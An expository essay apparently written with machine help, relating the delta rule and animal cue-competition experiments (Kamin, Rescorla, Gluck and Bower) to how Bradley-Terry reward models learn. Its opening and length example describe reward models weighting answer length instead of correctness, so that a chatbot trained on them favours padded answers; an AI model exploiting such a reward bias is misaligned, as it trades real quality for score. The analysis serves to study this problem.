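# The delta rule and cue competition in Bradley-Terry reward models

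## Conditioning experiments, reward models and learning from error

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to give answers that people like better. They usually fit the reward model to pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each training step changes the weights by a rule with the same form as the delta rule, which adjusts every weight in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. Psychologists know the delta rule as the Rescorla-Wagner model, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event signals another.

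Animals that learn from several signals, or cues, at once show cue competition. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* describes this as cues competing for predictive power over the outcome. A language model's answer also has many features, such as correctness, length and politeness. If these features compete for weight as cues do, a reward model can put its weight on the wrong one, and a chatbot trained on its scores will learn to favor that feature too.

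### A conditioning trial

In the textbook version of Ivan Pavlov's experiment, a bell rings, food follows, and after enough repetitions the dog salivates at the bell. Modern versions use responses that are easier to count. In *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016) kept mice at 85% of their normal weight to make them hungry. In each trial, a light came on in the chamber for ten seconds, and as it went off a sucrose pellet dropped into a small recess in the wall. The mice had ten trials a day, about four minutes apart. An infrared beam across the recess counted how often a mouse put its head in. A mouse that has learned that the light predicts food checks the recess while the light is still on, so the researchers measured learning as the rate of head entries during the light minus the rate in the ten seconds before it.

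The researchers then added a second cue, a burst of white noise that came on together with the light for eight days, with the pellet following both. They then tested each cue without food, presenting the noise alone ten times on one day and the light alone ten times on the next. The tests had to exclude food because a pellet after the noise would itself teach the mouse something about the noise. But trials without food also weaken the response, and the mice received two more days of light and noise with food between the first and second rounds of tests.

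While the light and the noise always come together, a mouse's behaviour doesn't show which cue it associates with the food. It would put its head in the recess whether it relied on the light, the noise or some of each. The researchers were testing for blocking, in which an already trained cue holds back learning about a new one, so they varied how much training each group first had with the light alone. In their first experiment, all the groups responded alike to the light and noise together but differed when the noise came alone.

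Psychologists call this the assignment of credit. Rescorla and Wagner proposed that all the cues on a trial share a single prediction error, the difference between what the animal expected from all of them together and what it got. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the Rescorla-Wagner model by far the most influential of those in which prediction error drives learning. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, objects that the rule needs discrete trials, with a definite moment at which an expected outcome fails to arrive. Many schedules have no such moments, because when shocks come at random times, nobody can count the occasions on which a shock did not happen. This objection is serious for animal learning but has little force against reward models, where every comparison is a separate event with its own label.

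Reward models are also easier to study because researchers can read their weights directly, even though they may not know what the weights mean. The strength of a mouse's association between the noise and food has to be inferred from behaviour, and head entries are an imperfect measure of it. Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fear of a tone and light together had already levelled off, yet further pairings with shock raised the response to each cue when the experimenters tested it separately.

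### How developers make a reward model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure that Lambert (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model further.

To produce preference data, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another AI system, labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Comparing answers is easier than grading them. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

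The reward model also starts out as a language model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses them to predict the next word. Developers replace the prediction layer with a score head, a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The rest of the network is called the backbone. The score head uses the hidden state at the end of the answer, because that state can draw on the prompt and the whole answer.

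Lambert reports that reward models are commonly trained for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a large reward model with a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. One pass gave the best results for that model too. *OR Else* (2026) trained only a head, on a backbone of about one billion parameters, using three passes over 8,000 pairs. That model ranked 60 to 61% of its own training pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

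After training, the reward model scores single answers. Developers may have a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they may use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the trouble with reward models comes from using them to score single answers when they were trained only to rank two answers to the same prompt.

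### The Bradley-Terry probability and loss

The formula that links scores to labels is older than the delta rule and comes from a different place. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors in a tournament. Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength p, and the chance that the first beats the second is

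P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

A player with twice the strength of an opponent wins two games in three. For reward models it is handier to work with the logarithm of the strength, r = log p, which can be any number, positive or negative. The same probability then becomes

P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Here the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 1/2, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95.

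The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly the scores fit a label. In words, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In symbols, with c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one,

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and to 0.05 when it leads by three. If the chosen answer trails by three points, the loss is 3.05, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it. The loss approaches zero as the lead grows but never reaches it.

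Researchers can use the Bradley-Terry model without believing that human preferences really work the way it assumes. It gives each answer a single score, and Fang and colleagues point out that such scores cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The model is appealing because it turns many labels into one quantity that a computer can minimize.

### Gradient descent and the linear reward

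Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the weights. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope, w ← w − η∇L, where the learning rate η scales the step. For example, take a single weight with the loss ½(w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −3, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises to 0.3. The slope there is −2.7, so the next step takes the weight to 0.57. The steps shrink because the slope of this loss equals the remaining error, w − 3, and in this sense the procedure learns from error. In practice, developers estimate the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time and use refinements such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. The comparison with the delta rule concerns plain gradient descent.

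The simplest reward to study is a linear one, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is a list of the answer's features and w is a list of weights. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, so a weight is the number of points that one more unit of its feature adds to the score. The standard reward model already has this form, with the hidden state at the end of the text as φ and the score head as w (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025). But the entries of a hidden state seldom match properties we can name, such as length or flattery. To study such properties, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines features as interpretable properties of an answer and takes the weights from the best linear fit to the reward over some collection of answers. These weights depend on the collection as well as on the reward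 model.

The linear form is exact for a linear score head trained on a frozen backbone, because the features stay fixed and only w changes. The head in *OR Else* contains an extra nonlinear layer, so freezing the backbone is not quite enough there. Developers usually train the backbone as well, which changes the features. Zhao describes the standard way to keep a linear description in that case. Close to its starting weights, a network's output is roughly its starting output plus a linear function of the changes in the weights, and the slopes of the output with respect to the weights serve as the features. The approximation is good when the network is very wide and its weights barely move. It breaks down when training builds new features, which is a large part of why people use deep networks. Results proved for the linear reward therefore hold for the head but are an approximation, of uncertain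 quality, for the whole network.

### Correctness and length

Most of what follows uses one example, in which answers differ in only two features. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the word count divided by 100. Suppose raters choose the correct answer, and that it is usually also the longer one, perhaps because a full solution takes more space than a failed one. In a typical pair, the right answer has 300 words and the wrong one has 200. The right answer's reward is then higher by the weight on correctness plus the weight on length.

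Three very different reward models handle that pair equally well. The table shows the probability that each assigns to the correct answer in the typical pair and in an unusual pair where the correct answer has 200 words and the wrong one has 300.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
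| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The typical pair corresponds to light and noise together. The unusual pair corresponds to the test with one cue at a time, because it separates the two features. Which row a real reward model resembles depends on how many unusual pairs the training data contain and how they affect training.

Length and quality are more closely linked in some datasets than in others. Lamparth and colleagues describe features like length as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, the link was weak, since chosen answers were on average fewer than three words longer than rejected ones.

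In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five real reward models on answers close to the unusual pair. They had a language model write three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model that scores answers by correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it is padded. None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had their natural lengths but picked the correct answer at a high rate once it was padded, which is what the bottom row of the table would produce. Several newer models marked padded answers down instead. Their makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think that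 such efforts can overshoot. Because the test used finished models, it shows the final weight but not how it developed during training.

Comparing a mouse in a conditioning experiment with a reward model raises three questions. Does cue competition still occur when the Bradley-Terry loss replaces squared error and a comparison of two answers replaces a single trial? Which features cancel when training subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so that no number of pairs can determine their weights? And which features differ together in every pair, so that no amount of training can separate their effects?

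## The Rescorla-Wagner model as least-squares learning

*A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) gives a rule for how an animal's expectation of food or shock changes from one trial to the next. Twelve years earlier, two engineers at Stanford had derived almost the same rule for a pattern-sorting machine, using squared error as the loss. Their derivation therefore also shows what an animal that follows the Rescorla-Wagner model is minimizing, which we need to know before asking what changes under the Bradley-Terry loss.

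### The two rules

In the Rescorla-Wagner model each cue i has an associative strength V_i. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV).

The animal's prediction is ΣV, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, or zero if no food comes, so λ − ΣV is the prediction error. The learning rate β depends on the outcome, while the salience α_i depends on the cue and is higher for a loud tone than for a faint one. Absent cues keep their strength. The model explains blocking because an older cue that already predicts the food leaves little error to strengthen a new one.

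Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, worked with numerical inputs. Input i has a value x_i and a weight w_i, and the prediction is the weighted sum w·x. If y is the desired output, the weights change by

Δw_i = η (y − w·x) x_i.

This is the delta rule. To derive it, take half the squared error on a single trial, L = ½(y − w·x)². Raising w_i a little raises the prediction by x_i times as much, so the slope of the loss is

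∂L/∂w_i = −(y − w·x) x_i.

A step of size η against this slope gives the rule. The half cancels the 2 from differentiating the square. Widrow and Hoff valued the rule partly because it made the slope easy to measure. The machine needed only the current inputs and the error on the current pattern, and it had to store nothing except its weights.

Getting from one rule to the other takes one more assumption, that a cue has the same intensity x_i every time it appears and an intensity of zero when it is absent. Let V_i = w_i x_i, the cue's contribution to the prediction. Multiplying the delta rule by x_i gives

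ΔV_i = x_i Δw_i = η x_i² (y − ΣV).

With y = λ this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, provided that

α_i β = η x_i².

A cue's salience is therefore proportional to its squared intensity, because intensity scales both the change in the cue's weight and that weight's contribution to the prediction. *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (Gluck and Bower, 1988) states the mapping for inputs of 0 and 1, where all cues are equally salient.

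### Three trials with a light and a tone

Suppose a light of intensity 1 and a tone of intensity 2 come on together and food follows. The outcome is 1, the learning rate η is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. The table shows the prediction and error on each trial, and the weights and strengths after that trial.

| Trial | Prediction | Error | w, light | w, tone | V, light | V, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
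| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

On the first trial, the delta rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 to the light's weight and 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the tone's. Multiplying the weights by the intensities gives strengths of 0.10 and 0.40. The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces the same strengths by updating them directly, without weights. Its α_i β is 0.1 for the light and 0.4 for the tone, so the first error of 1 adds 0.10 and 0.40. The second error is 0.5 and adds 0.05 and 0.20, and the third adds 0.025 and 0.10.

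The error halves each time because updating the two cues' strengths removes η(1² + 2²), or half, of it. A learning rate of 0.2 would remove the whole error in one trial, and any rate above 0.4 would make the error grow. The tone is twice as intense as the light and ends up with four times the light's strength, which is an example of overshadowing.

The two rules no longer match if the tone's intensity changes after training. Suppose the experimenter plays it at intensity 1 instead of 2. The delta rule has stored a weight of 0.4, so the tone now contributes 0.4 to the prediction. The Rescorla-Wagner model has stored a strength of 0.8 for the tone and has no term for a quieter one.

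Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, argue that the literature rarely defines salience well. They also think it can be circular, since learning is supposed to determine which cues matter, but a salience parameter partly sets this in advance. Equating salience with squared intensity doesn't really answer this objection, because the modeller chooses the intensity values and the theory doesn't determine whether a particular tone should count as a 2.

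The units of a reward model's numerical features affect how it learns. If length is the word count divided by 100, a 300-word answer has a length of 3. If length is the word count itself, the value is 300 and length's salience is ten thousand times greater. The best achievable fit is the same in both units, but under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the same error changes length's contribution to the prediction ten thousand times as much with the larger values. Optimizers such as AdamW reduce this effect.

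### Where the weights settle

The light and tone always brought food, so the error could fall to zero. Usually it can't, because the same cues sometimes precede food and sometimes don't. Suppose the trials come at random from a fixed mixture. The weights then stop drifting when the average change in each of them is zero:

E[(y − w·x) x_i] = 0 for every i,

where E is the average over trials. At this point the remaining error, multiplied by any cue's intensity, averages out to nothing. If some cue still went along with positive errors, its weight would still be rising. Collecting the conditions for all the cues into one equation gives

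E[xxᵀ] w = E[xy].

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix E[xxᵀ] is the average of x_i x_j, which measures how cues i and j occur together. The vector E[xy] describes how each cue goes with the outcome. Setting the slopes of the mean squared error to zero gives the same equation, and because that loss is convex, any solution is a minimum. The delta rule therefore moves the weights toward the least-squares solution, the one found by regressing the outcome on the cues. Gluck and Bower show that when there is only one solution, the expected weights converge to it from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough.

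There is only one solution if the matrix has an inverse. It has none if some combination of the cues is zero on every trial, as happens with the light and the tone. They always come together and the tone is always twice as intense, so both rows of the equation reduce to

w_light + 2 w_tone = 1.

Weights of 1 for the light and 0 for the tone satisfy this, as do 0 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the light's weight by 2 and lowering the tone's by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so this direction is unidentified. All these solutions fit the data equally well, and the starting weights determine which one the delta rule reaches. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.2 and 0.4, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If earlier training has given the light a weight of 1, adding the tone produces no error, and the weights stay at 1 and 0.

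Trials with the light alone would determine the weights. The only solution is 1 and 0 if food also follows the light alone, and 0 and 0.5 if it doesn't. In each case the weights predict every trial perfectly, so the solution is the same whether the extra trials make up half the total or one in a thousand, though learning approaches it much more slowly when they are rare.

When the least-squares solution is unique, salience affects only how fast the animal reaches it. Doubling a cue's intensity halves its final weight, so its final strength stays the same. Salience affects the final strengths only when more than one solution fits the data equally well, as with the light and tone, whose strengths of 0.2 and 0.8 are in the ratio of their squared intensities.

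### From Adaline to the conditioning laboratory

Widrow and Hoff built their machine, Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), to demonstrate artificial learning. An operator set sixteen switches in a four-by-four array to form a crude letter, and one more switch to set the desired output. Each switch in the array supplied an input of +1 or −1, and a seventeenth input was always +1. The operator read the error off a meter and adjusted the seventeen weights by hand, each by enough to remove a seventeenth of the error. When the meter showed no error, the operator moved on to the next letter. Since the square of every input is 1, this is the delta rule with η = 1/17. In one run, the machine learned to put the meter's needle at +60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F.

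The meter showed the error, which was the desired output minus the weighted sum before a threshold converted that sum to a yes or no. The loss was therefore an exact quadratic function of the weights, with a single minimum value.

The rule soon had practical uses, including cancelling noise on telephone lines. Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping it simple*, call its reappearance in psychology in 1972 an accidental rediscovery. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who worked on learning in artificial networks, pointed out in 1981 that the psychologists' rule and the engineers' rule were nearly identical. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) write that the match is unsurprising because psychologists and engineers faced similar functional demands. An animal and an adaptive filter both have to predict something from several signals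 and correct themselves as they go.

Sutton and Barto were by then trying to improve on the rule. The Rescorla-Wagner model treats a trial as a single event and makes no prediction about the interval between bell and food, although that interval strongly affects conditioning. Their replacement updates its predictions from moment to moment within a trial.

### Gluck and Bower's hypothetical patients

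*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists the model's uses outside animal learning, from social psychology to colour aftereffects. Gluck and Bower applied the model to how people learn categories, using an experiment in which least squares and simple counting give different answers.

Nineteen students diagnosed 250 imaginary patients. Each patient had at least one of four symptoms (bloody nose, stomach cramps, puffy eyes and discolored gums) and one of two invented diseases. A student saw the symptoms, chose a disease and then learned the correct diagnosis. One disease was three times as common as the other. The critical symptom was three times as likely in a patient with the rare disease as in one with the common disease. The two ratios cancel, so half of the patients with this symptom had the rare disease.

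Someone who counted cases would therefore put the chance of the rare disease, given the critical symptom, at 0.5. With outcomes of +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, the critical symptom's entry in E[xy] is zero, but the delta rule's least-squares weight for it is 0.43 in favour of the rare disease. When the critical symptom appeared in a patient with the common disease, other symptoms that pointed to the common disease usually appeared too, and their weights accounted for the diagnosis. In patients with the rare disease, the critical symptom appeared with far fewer other symptoms.

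After the 250 cases, the students estimated what fraction of patients with a given symptom had each disease. For the critical symptom, their average estimate for the rare disease was 0.67, well above the true 0.5. Gluck and Bower then tested 34 new students with one of the other symptoms changed into a strong sign of the rare disease and another into a strong sign of the common one. The critical symptom's least-squares weight dropped to 0.18, and the students' estimate dropped to 0.54. The critical symptom was still evenly split between the diseases, so a theory in which people learn about each symptom separately can't explain the drop in their estimate.

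The first result could also have arisen because students misread the question as being about patients who had only the critical symptom. Of those patients, 67% had the rare disease, so 0.67 would have been the right answer. Gluck and Bower rejected this as a full account because it fails for the other three symptoms. For example, students chose the rare disease for 25% of the patients who had only the second symptom, but when asked about patients with that symptom in general, they estimated that 46% had the disease.

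The students' actual diagnoses support the delta rule less than their estimates do. In the first experiment, the delta rule's predictions differed from the observed choices by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.03 for a model that learns the right odds for each of the fifteen possible combinations of symptoms. The evidence that the symptoms competed is stronger than the evidence that the students followed this particular rule. To predict choices with the delta rule, Gluck and Bower also had to pass its weighted sum through the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model. They applied this function only after learning, so the errors that trained the weights came from the raw sum.

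### How far the equivalence goes

Dawson (2008) compares the Rescorla-Wagner model with the perceptron, a simple neural network, and shows that the two can predict different results for some conditioning experiments even though they are formally equivalent. He attributes this to differences between their algorithms. The equivalence with least squares also depends on details that are easy to leave out of the formula.

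One of them is the learning rate. Rescorla and Wagner allowed one β for trials with the outcome and another for trials without it, and Hoppe and colleagues give the original values as 0.2 and 0.1. Take a single cue with a salience of 1 that brings food on half of its trials. Ordinary least squares gives it a strength of 0.5. With unequal rates the strength rises by 0.2(1 − V) on a food trial and falls by 0.1V on the others, and these balance at V = 2/3. The general equilibrium becomes

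E[β xxᵀ] w = E[β xy],

which is weighted least squares. Here an error on a food trial counts twice as much as an error on a trial without food. If some set of weights predicts every trial perfectly, as with the light and tone, the weighting doesn't matter because there is no error left to weight. Hoppe and colleagues would drop the second rate altogether. The usual reason for it is that food is more noticeable than its absence, but they point out that the reverse can hold when food nearly always comes.

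A constant learning rate also prevents the weights from settling completely when some error is unavoidable. If the same cue has a single rate of 0.1 and starts at the least-squares value of 0.5, the next trial moves it to 0.55 or 0.45, and in the long run it fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A rate of 0.01 cuts that to about 0.035. Widrow and Hoff called these movements "random excursions" and derived an approximate formula for the error they add. By that formula, correcting the whole error on every pattern leaves the mean squared error 50% above its minimum. Correcting half of it reduces the excess to 25% but makes learning half as fast. Yuille (2004), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, calculates the fluctuations for a broader family of Rescorla-Wagner rules.

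The wandering stops if the learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a version in which the animal tracks its uncertainty and learns more slowly as it becomes more certain. This version also explains why animals are slow to learn about a cue that they have already met many times without food. The original rule doesn't predict this effect, because before any food has come, the prediction and the outcome are both zero, so there is no error to learn from.

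The result also depends on how the modeller turns stimuli into numbers. Researchers who study animals often treat the conditioning box itself as a cue that is always present, which lets the model explain why a tone gains less strength if shocks also occur without it. This cue is equivalent to the constant term in a regression. When Gluck and Bower added such a cue to their model of the students, its predictions for the first experiment were about twice as far from the data. A modeller who can include the context for rats and leave it out for students has some freedom to fit the results.

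In the Rescorla-Wagner model, an absent cue in effect has an input of 0, so its weight doesn't change. A switch on Adaline that was off had an input of −1, so its weight changed too. Suppose the light appears without the tone, food follows and all the weights are zero. With η = 0.1, both codes raise the light's weight by 0.1, but the −1 code also lowers the tone's by 0.1. Animals sometimes behave more like Adaline. *Learning to predict* cites experiments in which animals learned about two cues together and then had further training with one of them, after which they responded less to the other. Coding absence as −1 can produce this effect, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't. If the model also has a constant input, both codes lead to the same least-squares predictions, though only the −1 code changes an absent cue's weight during learning.

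## How cues compete for a shared prediction error

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV), the sum ΣV includes every cue on the trial, so what one cue gains depends on the others. If another cue j had one more unit of strength, cue i would gain less by α_i β:

∂(ΔV_i)/∂V_j = −α_i β.

Under the delta rule, cues affect one another only through the shared prediction error. The salience of cue j doesn't appear in the formula, so a bright light doesn't reduce what a tone gains until the light has gained some strength. On the first trial, each cue gains as much as it would have alone.

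Earlier theories held that an animal learns about a cue whenever the cue and the outcome occur close together. In the same notation, a contiguity rule of this kind is

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − V_i).

Each cue now has its own error, and the strength of cue j has no effect on cue i. *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* describes this as the assumption that conditioned stimuli are independent. With only one cue the two rules are identical, so an experiment needs at least two cues to tell them apart.

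### Blocking

Suppose αβ is 0.2 for each of two cues, A and B, and λ is 1. Each trial with A alone removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten trials V_A is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893. When B is added, the remaining error is 0.107. The two cues share it equally, so V_B ends near 0.05. Without the earlier training, A and B would have shared an error of 1, and V_B would have ended at 0.5.

Under the contiguity rule, B reaches a strength of 0.893 after ten trials alongside A, regardless of what the animal learned about A before. A reaches 0.988. An animal that added the two strengths would expect 1.88 when the outcome is worth 1. Competition prevents this because the shared error reaches zero once the cues together predict the correct value.

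Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in rats before Rescorla and Wagner published their model. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. A three-minute cue then came on from time to time and ended with a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock presses the bar less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total for the cue and the three minutes before it. This suppression ratio is 0.5 if the cue has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing during the cue.

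The cues were a noise, an overhead light, or both together. The table shows the median ratio for each group's first test trial with the light alone. The results for 4 noise trials and for 24 joint trials come from Kamin's companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*. The last column shows the light's strength under the delta rule, again with α β at 0.2 for both cues, an illustrative value not fitted to the rats' data.

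| Training before the test | Suppression ratio, light | V, light |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 4 of noise, then 8 of both | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of both | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 16 of noise, then 24 of both | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 24 of noise only | 0.44 | 0 |
| 8 of both, then 16 of noise | 0.25 | 0.49 |

A low ratio means strong fear, so one column should fall as the other rises, and this holds in every row but the last. The delta rule does not change the strength of an absent cue, so noise training after the joint trials should not have weakened the response to the light. Kamin used evidence from other control groups to attribute that difference to the four days that passed before the test. Blocking also occurred when the rats learned about the light first instead of the noise.

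The rats' behaviour ruled out Kamin's original idea that the noise held their attention so firmly that they failed to notice the light. In 153 rats that had received 16 noise trials, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when the light first joined the noise, before the shock on that trial. The rats were pressing the bar more, so they had noticed the light. Kamin then tested whether blocking would disappear if the light signalled something new, by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the joint trials began. The ratio for the light was 0.14, compared with 0.36 in rats that had received the stronger shock throughout. To explain all these results, Kamin proposed that animals learn only when the outcome surprises them. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a stronger shock has a higher λ, which creates a new error for the cues to share. If λ rises from 1 to 2 when B joins A, B ends at 0.55.

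Some of Kamin's results fit the model less well. A new light has no strength, so adding it should leave the prediction unchanged, but it made the rats less afraid. To look for traces of learning about the light, Kamin paired it with shock four times at the end of the experiment. Rats that had experienced the light and noise together eight times learned faster than rats that had experienced only the noise, with median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38 respectively. But rats that had experienced the two together once also had a ratio of 0.28, so all the detectable learning about the light had happened on the first joint trial. In the worked example, the first joint trial accounts for only 40% of what B eventually gains. Kamin proposed that the shock was slightly surprising on that trial because the unfamiliar combination had weakened the rats' expectation of it.

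### Overshadowing and overexpectation

When two cues appear together from the start, they receive the same error on every trial, so their gains stay in the ratio of their saliences. Training stops when the strengths add up to λ, which gives

V_i = λ α_i / Σα.

When a light with an α β of 0.3 and a noise with an α β of 0.1 are trained together, the light ends at 0.75 and the noise at 0.25, although either would have reached 1 alone. This effect is called overshadowing. Under the delta rule, it is absent on the first trial and grows to its full size by the end of training.

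Kamin produced strong overshadowing by pairing the light with a faint 50-decibel noise instead of the usual 80-decibel one. After eight trials, the median ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. When Kamin repeated the experiment with the 4-milliamp shock, the rats almost stopped pressing during either cue. Kamin inferred that overshadowing is a hidden case of blocking, in which the animal learns about the stronger cue first and that cue then blocks the weaker one. With a strong shock, the animal learns about both cues quickly, so neither gets far enough ahead to block the other.

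The delta rule is consistent with part of this account. As the more salient cue gains strength, it reduces the error that would otherwise have strengthened the fainter one, though both gain from the first trial onward. The result with the strong shock is harder to explain. A higher λ increases both strengths, so the noise may become strong enough to stop a rat pressing the bar, but its share of the total is still a quarter.

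Overexpectation occurs when cues together predict more than the reward that follows. Suppose an animal has learned about A and B on separate trials until each has a strength of 1. Together they predict 2, but the usual food is still worth 1, so the error is −1. With αβ at 0.2, both strengths fall to 0.8 after one trial together and 0.68 after two, and they eventually settle at 0.5, even though food came every time. Under the contiguity rule, both would have stayed at 1.

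Rescorla and Wagner knew about blocking when they designed their model, so explaining it was a weaker test of the model than predicting a new effect. Soto's *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* lists overexpectation among the effects that models of this kind predicted before experiments showed them.

### The context as a competing cue

Food can also arrive when the experimenter has presented no cue. Only the context, the conditioning box that is always present, can then predict it. Suppose food comes in half of all periods, whether or not a tone sounds. Periods without the tone bring the context's strength to 0.5, where the average error is zero. The context then already predicts the right amount when the tone sounds, so the tone's strength ends at 0.

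More generally, let food come with probability p₁ when the tone sounds and p₀ when it doesn't. The strengths then settle around

V_context = p₀ and V_tone = p₁ − p₀,

which are also the least-squares values. Early in training, the tone does gain some strength, because the context hasn't yet caught up. Later trials remove it.

Like any other cue, the context has a salience and a strength that changes with the shared error. It differs from the tone only in always being present. If the model left out the context, the tone's strength would be p₁ no matter how often food came without the tone.

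Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether rats are sensitive to this difference in probabilities. (The "CS", or conditioned stimulus, is the cue.) The measure of fear was again how much the cue reduced bar pressing for food. In the first experiment, 24 rats heard twelve two-minute tones in each of five daily sessions. One group received twelve shocks a session at random times, regardless of the tone. A second group had the same schedule, but without the shocks that fell outside a tone. A third group received as few shocks as the second, about 2.4 a session, but at random times. Only the second group became afraid of the tone, although the first had received as many shocks during it.

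A second experiment, with 80 rats in ten groups, varied the two probabilities separately. The probability of a shock in any two-minute period was 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0 during the tone, and equal or lower without it. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone. For a given probability during the tone, rats that were shocked more often at other times feared the tone less. Rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and 0 otherwise received only about six shocks during the tone in all of training. They still feared it considerably more than rats with a probability of 0.4 throughout, which received about 24 shocks during the tone.

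The formula p₁ − p₀ matches these results, including the absence of fear when the probabilities are equal. Unequal learning rates for trials with and without shock would change the exact strengths, but the strength at equal probabilities would still be zero. Rescorla's explanation in 1968 was that shocks during the tone produce fear and shocks at other times produce inhibition of fear. Rescorla thought it "perhaps fortuitous" that the two cancelled at equal probabilities. In the later model with Wagner, the cancellation follows from the shared error. To apply that model here, however, a modeller has to divide the eight minutes between tones into imaginary trials with the context alone, the kind of step Gallistel objects to.

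### Whether animals follow the rule

Cue competition follows mathematically from the delta rule, as the examples above show. Psychologists disagree about whether animals learn by this rule, but that empirical question doesn't matter for reward models, because developers choose the update rule and a computer carries it out. The logistic loss changes how the error is calculated, and the effects of that change have to be derived mathematically because experiments on rats can't show them.

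The best-known review of the model's record is *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Miller, Barnet and Grahame, 1995). They credit the model with stimulating research and new theories, but warn against regarding it as correct or using its predictions to judge other models. The second warning was aimed at researchers who had begun to treat equivalence to the Rescorla-Wagner model as a benchmark for neural networks, and who often achieved it by building in the delta rule. The model still remained popular. *Theories of Associative Learning* (2001) reports more than 330 citations between 1981 and 1985 and more than 480 between 1995 and 1999.

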